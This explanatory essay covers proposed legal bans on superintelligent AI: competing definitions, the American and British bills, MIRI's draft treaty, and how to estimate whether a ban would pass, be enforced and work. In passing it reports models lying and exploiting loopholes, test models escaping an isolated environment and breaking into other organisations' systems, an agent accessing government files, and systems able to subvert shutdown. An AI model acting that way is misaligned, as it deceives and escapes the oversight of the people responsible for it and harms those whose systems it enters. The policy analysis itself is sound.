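# Legal bans on dangerous AI development: whether they would work, and how to estimate the probability

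## What a ban is, and the three steps it must pass

A legal ban on dangerous AI development is a law or treaty that forbids building a certain class of AI systems and sets penalties for violators. It may bind one country or many. Most proposals target artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that substantially exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several companies aim to build one. Supporters of a ban want to prevent a catastrophe, which here means AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

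### Why some experts fear superintelligence and others do not

Proposals define superintelligence slightly differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the two best-known public appeals on the subject, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. An AI that outperformed all humans at every cognitive task except writing novels would meet only the first definition. Both definitions go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that performs at human level across cognitive tasks.

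Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Their argument for the danger is fairly representative, and it starts with how AI systems are made. Instead of writing a system's behaviour line by line, engineers use an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them by hand. Existing models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to stop them. If a later system were far more capable than people and had goals that did not include human survival, it might disable humanity on purpose, for instance to stop people from building a rival AI, or destroy it as a side effect of pursuing something else, and humanity would have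 no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

The first half of this argument describes existing systems, and anyone can check it, but the second half is extrapolation. Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend their claim that developers will fail to solve the problem in time. They think it is enough that success is far from guaranteed.

Many people in the field find that much plausible. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scher and colleagues collect several estimates of the risk. In a 2023 survey of people at the leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.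 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has spoken of a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. These estimates are answers to different questions, and none is based on past cases, since there are none, so they are poor evidence of how large the danger is, though good evidence that informed people take it seriously.

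The doubters fall into two groups, and the first doubts the danger. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises an online debate about pausing AI, held in September 2023. In it, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that developers' success in making language models behave, for example by refusing to produce racist text, suggests that aligning AI with human intentions is going fairly well. Other participants replied that a system with quite different goals would also behave well for as long as people had power over it, so good behaviour now is weak evidence of alignment. The participants did not settle the question.

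Others accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that a ban is the right response. Belrose also expected a pause to push research into illegal laboratories and countries with laxer rules, where people would take less care. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thinks it more likely than not that a world which never gets AI will meet with disaster within a century, through engineered diseases or social decay.

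David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the same debate, thought afterwards that most of the disagreement was about predictions and hardly any about values. That seems right, since a ban's drawbacks look worth accepting to someone who expects alignment to fail but not to someone who expects it to succeed.

### What a ban is not

People use the word "ban" loosely, and several neighbouring ideas travel under the same name.

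A *pause* is a ban with a planned end or a condition for lifting it. Alexander distinguishes several versions, the simplest of which stops development for a fixed period, such as six months. A "surgical" pause starts at the last moment before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the cautious side's lead allows. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the pause lasts a little under two years. A "regulatory" pause lasts until governments have set up an agency that can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. A total stop goes further and has no planned end. A leading company could carry out a surgical pause alone, without any law requiring it, in which case the pause would not be a ban.

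*Licensing* permits development, but only by those who first satisfy a regulator. Manheim proposed something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine the most advanced ones closely. In practice, a strict enough licence comes close to a ban. Alexander compares this to San Francisco, where he says regulators almost never approve new housing, though no law forbids it. But licensing, unlike a ban, works only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous system and test it without disaster. Anyone who expects a superintelligent system to deceive its examiners, or to do harm from inside the test environment, would therefore not rely on licensing.

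A company that makes a *voluntary commitment* limits its own conduct and can later lift the limit. Two examples appeared on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it in research on more capable successors. The statement from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that the company must keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) quotes them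 as writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They asked other developers to make the same promise. But the limits would rise as safety methods improved, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a company that breaks the agreement.

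Amodei does want binding law. According to Diario TI, he would let public agencies or licensed outside testers block the training or release of a model, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. This is a kind of licensing that would slow development but would not prohibit superintelligence.

Finally, a *ban on particular uses* forbids people from doing certain things with AI but lets them build the systems. One example is arms control for autonomous weapons, which the Future of Life Institute also supports. A use ban suits harms that someone has to choose to commit. It does little about a system that might escape control in the laboratory before anyone uses it, so people who fear that outcome want the law to act on development. A ban on developing superintelligence need not affect the AI that people already use, and the draft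 treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave current applications available.

Actual proposals mix these types. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, place a temporary pause on other advanced systems, and create a federal approval scheme for releasing them (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

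### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The public campaign began with a much smaller request. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. During it, the laboratories were to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories could not agree quickly. It collected 31,810 signatures.

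The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, stressed that the request was narrow. It applied to a handful of developers and did not affect other research or products already on the market. A regulator could decide which models to cover by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FAQs cited as a precedent the biologists who halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, agreed on rules for resuming them.

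The companies went on to build more powerful models. Even among people who feared AI, few really supported a six-month pause. The organisers of the September 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for it, although many participants had signed the letter. Signatories had treated the letter as a compromise between positions they actually held. One reason for the lack of support, according to Alexander, is that companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next large training run, so the pause might not have slowed them down. Another is that chips would have kept improving during the pause, so developers could have made one large jump at the end instead of several small ones, which is arguably worse.

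On 22 October 2025 the institute launched a new statement, which instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports building it. More than 800 people had signed at the launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the institute's count later reached 134,015. The first signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

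Signatories disagreed about whether the 2025 statement is a call for a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definitions above, it is a ban, and it is also a pause of unknown length, because it has conditions for lifting. The label matters less than what happens if nobody acts further. Development would resume after six months under the 2023 letter, whereas the 2025 prohibition would stay in place until those who want to build superintelligence show that it is safe and that the public wants it.

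A one-sentence statement cannot specify who judges the scientific consensus or what happens to a company that ignores the rule. The 2026 bills and the MIRI draft treaty are attempts to supply such details.

### Passed, enforced, effective

Suppose that a legislature takes up one of these proposals. Three things have to happen before the ban does any good.

A ban must be *passed*, meaning that it becomes binding law in one country or by treaty. Most bills fail at this step, and Cappelletti reported that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

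A ban must be *enforced*, meaning that the authorities prevent or stop violations for as long as the world needs the rule. Sustaining enforcement that long is the hardest part, because training methods grow more efficient every year. Alexander expects that one day, perhaps decades from now, people could train an advanced system on a laptop. Inspectors who can uphold a rule today by watching a few large data centres would then need quite different methods.

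Third, a ban must be *effective*, meaning that it lowers the probability of catastrophe. A ban can pass the first two steps and still fail this one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even if American companies fully obeyed such a law, it might make the world hardly any safer.

Call the outcome in which all three happen "success". Its probability is

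P(success) = P(passed) × P(enforced | passed) × P(effective | passed and enforced)

The upright bar means "given that", so P(B|A), a *conditional probability*, is the probability of B in those cases where A has happened. For example, a commuter has to change trains, and her first train is on time on 80% of days. She catches the second train 90% of the time when the first is on time and 10% of the time when it is late. The probability that the first train is on time *and* she catches the second is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. She catches the second train on 74% of all days, but multiplying 0.8 by 0.74 would give the wrong answer, about 0.59, because the 74% includes the days when the first train is late, which the 0.8 has already excluded.

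The same goes for a ban. The second factor concerns how well governments would enforce a ban in a world where one has passed and where, presumably, many politicians have come to fear superintelligence. That world differs from today's, in which no government has passed a ban. The third factor likewise assumes that the ban exists and that the authorities enforce it.

For a minimal example, give each step an even chance:

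0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 500 contain a ban, 250 contain a ban that holds, and 125 contain a ban that holds and lowers the risk. The remaining 875 are not all catastrophes, because in many of them superintelligence may turn out to be controllable, nobody may manage to build it, or some other measure may prevent catastrophe. The formula gives the chance that a ban helps, which is different from the chance that humanity survives.

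The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs may be wrong, and people worry about errors in both directions. One worry is that hopeful people rate every step too high, a tendency psychologists call optimistic bias. Multiplication compounds the error. A campaigner who puts each of the three steps at 0.8 instead of 0.5 gets 0.512, about four times the earlier result, though no single number looks outrageous.

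Conversely, anyone can make an outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Passage through the US Congress, for instance, could become five: a committee approves the bill, party leaders schedule a vote, the House agrees, the Senate agrees, and the president signs. If each step gets a probability of 0.7, the product is about 0.17, even before accounting for enforcement. But party leaders seldom schedule a vote on a major bill without counting heads first, so once a vote is scheduled, the later steps should get probabilities much higher than 0.7. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. A sceptic can commit it in good faith, with each number looking reasonable on its own, as the campaigner's numbers did.

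## What the law would forbid

People who disagree about whether a ban would work may have different bans in mind. A law has to define what it forbids, and the definition affects how many legislators will vote for the law, how easily inspectors can spot violations, and how much safer the world becomes if everyone obeys.

### Four ways to draw the line

An *outcome* definition identifies the forbidden AI by the harm it could cause, such as human extinction. It covers only what people fear, so the maker of a harmless product has little reason to object. It also never goes out of date, because it applies to a dangerous system however engineers built it. But nobody can tell by examining an AI whether it could cause extinction.

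A *capability* definition describes what a system can do, usually in comparison with people. Testers can measure many capabilities before a system does any harm, although the results depend on which tasks and which people they choose for the comparison. A more awkward problem is that testers can examine a system only once it exists, so a developer might break the law before finding out that the system is illegal.

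A definition based on *training compute* limits the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. A company can calculate this number in advance from the speed of its chips and the planned length of the run, and an inspector can estimate it without understanding the model. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models whose developers have extra safety duties. But compute only loosely predicts how dangerous a model will be. Engineers also learn to get more from each operation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over the years.

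The law can also forbid a *type of research*, such as letting AI systems design their own successors or looking for cheaper training methods. This would slow the improvements in methods that otherwise erode compute limits. However, research is hard to police because people can develop new ideas without the large power supply that makes a data centre easier to detect. Some of this research also has harmless uses, since a technique that cuts the cost of training by 90% would help a hospital as much as a superintelligence project.

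### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced a reworded version on 23 September.

The early version comes from a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Its definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The first part covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many different fields or kinds of work, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out a seizure of power from humanity, for instance by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government.

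By 23 September the sponsors were describing a narrower ban. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says the first limb covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The bill itself refers to most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An AI that only matches people is no longer covered, so a system at the level usually called AGI could be legal under this limb. The second limb now mentions destroying humanity as well as disempowering it, and the press release no longer includes "undermining" the government, a word that a prosecutor might have stretched to cover a program that writes effective propaganda.

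The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. These conditions depend on the bureaucracy and have little to do with progress in safety research. A president could end the pause early by hiring quickly and issuing minimal rules. It might also last for years if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders.

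Stan reports that after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). So for systems short of superintelligence, the bill would replace a temporary ban with licensing.

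The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor the most advanced systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but could do so only if it found the system while people could still destroy it. The United States would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and would use export controls to hinder its development abroad.

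Individuals who violate or try to evade the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and never do business again.

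The bill is least clear about warning signs. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. But Stan reports that the section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Models already lie to users, so a flat ban on systems that can deceive would outlaw products that millions of people use, whereas a warning sign would only give the department a reason to look more closely. The 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is similarly ambiguous. It lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban, but it also gives the new agency the job of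 removing dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could repair such a system and keep it.

Casar also said that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement". *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, in Common Dreams, describes this as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If the law used that definition, a company might comply by employing one engineer to approve each step. The ban would have to specify how much human input is enough, which is hard when people and AI systems write code together.

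### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, presented his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as a private member's bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Private members' bills rarely become law, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support this one.

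ControlAI's draft *UK ASI Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in their work. This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. The bill that Sobel presented, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, uses almost the same words.

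A system that outperforms people in nearly every field and reliably follows its operators' instructions falls under the first limb of the American definition. It is arguably legal in Britain, because it does not get round anyone's authority. The British definition could cover a system with mediocre general knowledge but an exceptional ability to break into computer networks and copy itself, while the first American limb would not. The British definition is closer to what people who worry about loss of control fear, but it includes no comparison that a tester could make with an ordinary exam.

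A recent incident shows how hard the British test would be to apply. In September 2026, Global News reported, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into the website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. If the same thing happened to a British government site, the agent would have circumvented someone's controls, but a court would still have to decide whether reading those files shows a capacity for *serious* damage to national security, and whether the people whose controls failed count as "relevant human authorities". If that phrase covers only organs of the state, an AI that escaped from its own developer would fall outside the definition until it could also circumvent the state's controls.

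Sobel's earlier proposal for a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, used yet another definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a system that could seize control of one country without disturbing any others might not qualify.

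The bill of 8 September defines superintelligence, but it would also monitor and restrict the precursors of such systems. It would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and it would require the government to seek an international agreement for a global ban.

### Why a ban on an outcome needs precursors

One legal argument for including precursors in the ban is that criminal law usually acts only after someone has caused harm. The state then punishes that person and relies on the example to deter others. This works tolerably well for burglary, but it cannot work for extinction, because no court would be left to hold a trial.

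The state therefore has to act before the harm. But to convict somebody at that stage under an outcome definition, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system *could* disempower humanity, and no safe experiment would prove it. The defence needs only a credible expert who disagrees, and such experts are easy to find because the field is divided on whether superintelligence is dangerous at all. The defendant can also argue that the law doesn't give fair notice, since American courts can strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for people to tell in advance whether an act is a crime.

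So the law has to forbid something that comes earlier and that an inspector can observe. Drink-driving laws, for example, set a limit for alcohol in the blood, so the police need not show that a particular driver was going to crash. Similarly, nuclear controls cover enriched uranium as well as finished bombs.

The argument is strong against a criminal ban that relies on outcome alone, but weaker against other uses of an outcome definition. A regulator that can order a halt on reasonable suspicion does not need to meet a criminal standard of proof. An outcome clause can also serve as a fallback for systems that no drafter foresaw, but companies cannot use it day to day to work out what they may build.

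Precursor bans also catch harmless work. A ban on programs that deceive humans would cover one that plays poker, and a ban on programs that modify their own functions would cover one that tunes its own settings. A model with enough chemical knowledge to help design medicines may also have enough to help a poisoner. Each precursor added to the law puts more ordinary research at risk of prosecution, and small laboratories are the least able to afford lawyers.

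Defenders of precursor bans can reply that all preventive rules forbid some acts that would have been harmless. Most people who drive slightly over the alcohol limit would have got home safely, but the law forbids it anyway because accidents can do serious harm and a taxi is cheap. The comparison is partly fair, but governments chose alcohol limits after counting many thousands of accidents. Nobody has comparable data linking a precursor to superintelligence, so any list of precursors is based on theory.

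They can also point out that a well-chosen precursor affects few people. A limit of 10^25 operations, for example, affects a small number of rich companies and nearly no universities or hospitals. This reply works for high compute limits but hardly at all for a phrase like "deceive humans".

Exemptions are another remedy. Casar stressed that his bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hopes for. A regulator could approve work that meets the definition of a precursor but is plainly safe. But this would make the ban more like licensing, and it would depend on the regulator's judgement in the same way.

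### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI goes furthest in restricting precursors. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but its rules cover computing and research, so inspectors need not decide whether a machine is superintelligent. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

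Limits on hardware support these limits on training. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is hardware that matches the performance of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed and might achieve 40% of that in real training, so 16 of them would manage about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, someone cheating with one unmonitored set of chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which training must be monitored, and about five years to reach 10^24, the level at which it is prohibited.

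A cheater with 100 such sets working together would need only 18 days for the prohibited run. This helps explain why the draft restricts research that endangers the verifiability of the agreement, as well as research that advances towards superintelligence. A method for training one model efficiently on small groups of chips in a hundred different towns, for example, might harm nobody and make no model more capable, but it would make the limit on unmonitored hardware much less useful to a treaty that depends on counting chips.

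The draft is much clearer than either bill about what a company may do right away. It is also much stricter, since its ceiling is a tenth of the threshold at which the American pause begins.

### Hard cases

The table applies the rules to three kinds of model. Each entry is a judgement about how a court or inspector would probably read their wording.

| Rule | Leading model of September 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | Small model improved after training |
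|---|---|---|---|
| US bill, 3 September: "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably forbidden | Arguable | Forbidden if the improvement is large and easy to make |
| US bill, 23 September: "exceeds" humans across most domains | Arguable | Probably legal | Depends on the result |
| Able to disempower humanity, or to damage UK security by defeating the authorities | Very hard to prove | Very hard to prove | Very hard to prove |
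| US pause: 10^25 operations or more | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| MIRI draft: more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on which training counts |

The phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" may or may not cover the leading model, depending on which humans the law means. A leading model can write working software and prove a theorem, which most adults cannot, but it looks much less impressive compared with the best specialist in each field. The American wording leaves this question open, whereas the Future of Life Institute's definition requires AI to outperform *all* humans.

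Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" removes the ties but leaves that question unanswered. It also raises the problem of what counts as "most domains", which depends on how one divides up human thought. Someone who counts mathematics as one domain will get a different total from someone who splits it into twenty branches. A company that chooses its own list of domains can probably stay below half.

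DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. By MIRI's figure, it took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is four times the ceiling in the draft agreement and less than half the American threshold. People have used R1 for well over a year without a catastrophe, so critics can fairly say that MIRI's rule would have forbidden something harmless. The best defence is that the ceiling needs a safety margin, because the same number of operations will produce a stronger model with the methods of 2030 than with those of early 2025. The rule would also not necessarily take R1 away from its users, since the draft restricts new training and leaves current applications available.

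R1 also illustrates the third case. DeepSeek made it by further training an earlier model, which took a small part of the total compute but greatly improved the model's reasoning. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^23 operations, which is legal under MIRI's ceiling, and later uses another 2 × 10^23 to improve it. The model is illegal only if the law counts the two runs together, for a total of 1.1 × 10^24, so a compute limit needs a rule for adding up training runs.

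Even a good rule for adding up training misses improvements that involve no training. Developers can give a finished model better tools, let it reason for longer before it answers, or set many copies to work on one problem. A capability definition handles these cases better because it applies to the finished system. The American summary of 3 September went further by including systems that someone could easily modify to cross the capability threshold. That would stop a developer from releasing a model just below the threshold for customers to push over it. But it might also make a developer criminally liable because someone else invented a new modification technique after the model's release.

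### How the definition changes the estimate

A narrow ban is easier to pass because few companies lose money if it forbids only machines that nobody can yet build, and legislators can vote for it without taking a product away from their constituents. Some potential allies find the American bill too broad. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the danger but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

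A narrow ban may also be easier to enforce, because developers have little reason to break it. If the law sets a very high compute limit, they can stay below it and look for better methods instead. Official records will then show perfect compliance, but the probability of catastrophe may hardly fall, because companies are still working towards the same systems. A strict ban covers more ways of building those systems, but more legislators will oppose it and more people will have a motive to cheat.

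Two hypothetical bans, with invented numbers, illustrate the trade-off. Both limit training compute. The narrow ban sets its ceiling far above any run so far, and the strict ban uses MIRI's ceiling.

| | P(passed) | P(enforced, given passed) | P(effective, given passed and enforced) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Strict ban | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.030 |

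On these numbers the two bans have about the same chance of success, for opposite reasons, though different guesses would favour one or the other. A more important danger is changing the definition partway through the estimate. Somebody might judge the chance of passage by imagining a modest bill that many politicians could accept, judge enforcement by how willingly companies would comply with that bill, and then judge effectiveness by imagining the strict treaty. The result, for a law that nobody has proposed, would be 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144, about five times the figure for the strict ban and six times the figure for the narrow one.

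## Whether a ban would be passed

A forecast that "a ban will pass" could refer to a national statute, an agreement between the United States and China, or a global treaty, and these differ greatly in probability. A single country can pass a national statute on its own. In the United States, both chambers of Congress have to approve the same text, and then either the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber override the veto. An agreement between the United States and China requires two rival governments to agree, but it may not need approval from Congress. A president can make some international agreements on his own authority, whereas a formal treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A global treaty also needs many other states to ratify it, and it binds only those that do.

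Signing a treaty against dangerous AI development would not count as passing a ban, because a government's signature does not make a treaty binding. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, for example, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

A global treaty that includes both the United States and China cannot be more probable than an agreement of any kind that includes both. But Congress could ban superintelligence without any treaty, and a president could sign an agreement that Congress then refuses to write into domestic law.

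### How often bills become law

Fewer than 2% of the bills introduced in the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 became law. Members introduced more than 16,000 bills, and 274 were enacted. Members of the next Congress introduced about as many bills. The Sanders–Casar bill is number 10538 in the House and number 5493 in the Senate, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

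This base rate is only a starting point. It is too low for a bill that party leaders want, because members introduce many bills just to make a point. It also doesn't count bills that become law as part of a larger package. But it is too high for an ambitious bill, because many of the bills that pass are minor, such as those that rename post offices.

New cabinet departments are a closer comparison, because the Sanders–Casar bill would create one. Congress has created two since 1980, Veterans Affairs in 1988 and Homeland Security in 2002. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to Homeland Security, but even after that shock, creating the department took 14 months and the support of President George W. Bush, who at first resisted the idea and later asked for it.

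Earlier AI bills give little reason to expect that Congress would pass a ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti reported in September 2026 that lawmakers had struggled to unite even around much milder AI rules. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but the Act bans a particular use that hardly anyone wanted to defend.

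According to The Standard, the Sanders–Casar bill is still with the oversight committee in the House and the commerce committee in the Senate. Nearly every bill goes to a committee, so this is not evidence about whether it will pass. If the bill is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Two forecasts that look contradictory

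Few people have published probabilities for a ban. In June 2026, 29 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined forecast of a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett put the chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%.

Barnett's probability is at least twice that of the Metaculus forecasters, but the two forecasts are about different events. The Metaculus forecast is about a US–China treaty, whereas Barnett's event could also come about through national statutes, or through licensing so strict that companies stop applying. Barnett's event also has no deadline in 2030, which makes a large difference. If the chance of a US–China treaty is the same every year, a 5% chance between June 2026 and the end of 2029 is about 1.5% a year, or about 30% over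 25 years. That is in the middle of Barnett's range, though the assumption of a constant chance is crude.

Barnett's event is harder to bring about in another respect, because restrictions that delay AI for ten years have to be binding, and governments have to enforce them for most of that time. The Metaculus question might resolve as "yes" if two presidents signed a weak treaty that delayed nothing. Barnett's range therefore covers much of the second step in the chain as well as the first, so multiplying it by a separate probability of enforcement would count the same difficulty twice.

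Neither forecast deserves much weight. One comes from only 29 people, who answered before the incidents of July 2026 and the midterm elections in November. Barnett's range is wide enough to include both "unlikely" and "as likely as not". His forecast doesn't look like wishful thinking, though, because he argued in the September 2023 debate that a pause might last far longer than its supporters intended, which he saw as a danger.

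### Did the accidents of 2026 create the political will?

Supporters of a ban often expect an accident to change politicians' minds, and the events of 2026 partly test that expectation. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

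Politicians in Washington reacted quickly to the escapes. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in early September ten House members from both parties cited them in asking their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills already before Congress. Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. MeriTalk reported that his office named the incidents at all three companies as a reason for the bill. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

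Some of the companies' staff backed him. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Employees also made their own appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

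Their employers wanted something milder. Amodei had called on the industry to pace its development of AI, and he wanted a law closer to licensing than to a ban. In September he and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The accord did not rule out later regulation, but it gave politicians who opposed a statute a reason to say that companies were already dealing with the problem.

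Trump took the opposite position from Sanders. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though Common Dreams points out that he seemed to use the word as a grander name for AI. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409, which sets out his administration's policy, rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

In Britain, 11 MPs supported Sobel's kill-switch amendment in May 2026, before the incidents, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. By mid-September, more than 70 members of the two houses had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's ban, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). These counts allow only a rough before-and-after comparison, because they concern different proposals and the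 second includes members of the House of Lords. Sobel also wrote in July that over 125 parliamentarians had joined a coalition that supports binding rules on the most powerful AI. Campaigners had therefore already won over many more people than the May figure suggests, though some who favoured rules in general may not have wanted a ban.

The government turned the bill down, but Figueiredo reported that ministers were open to narrower measures on national security. The second reading, at which members first debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to go much further, mainly because ministers did not support it. In Britain ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so a private member's bill that they oppose can fail because the house runs out of time.

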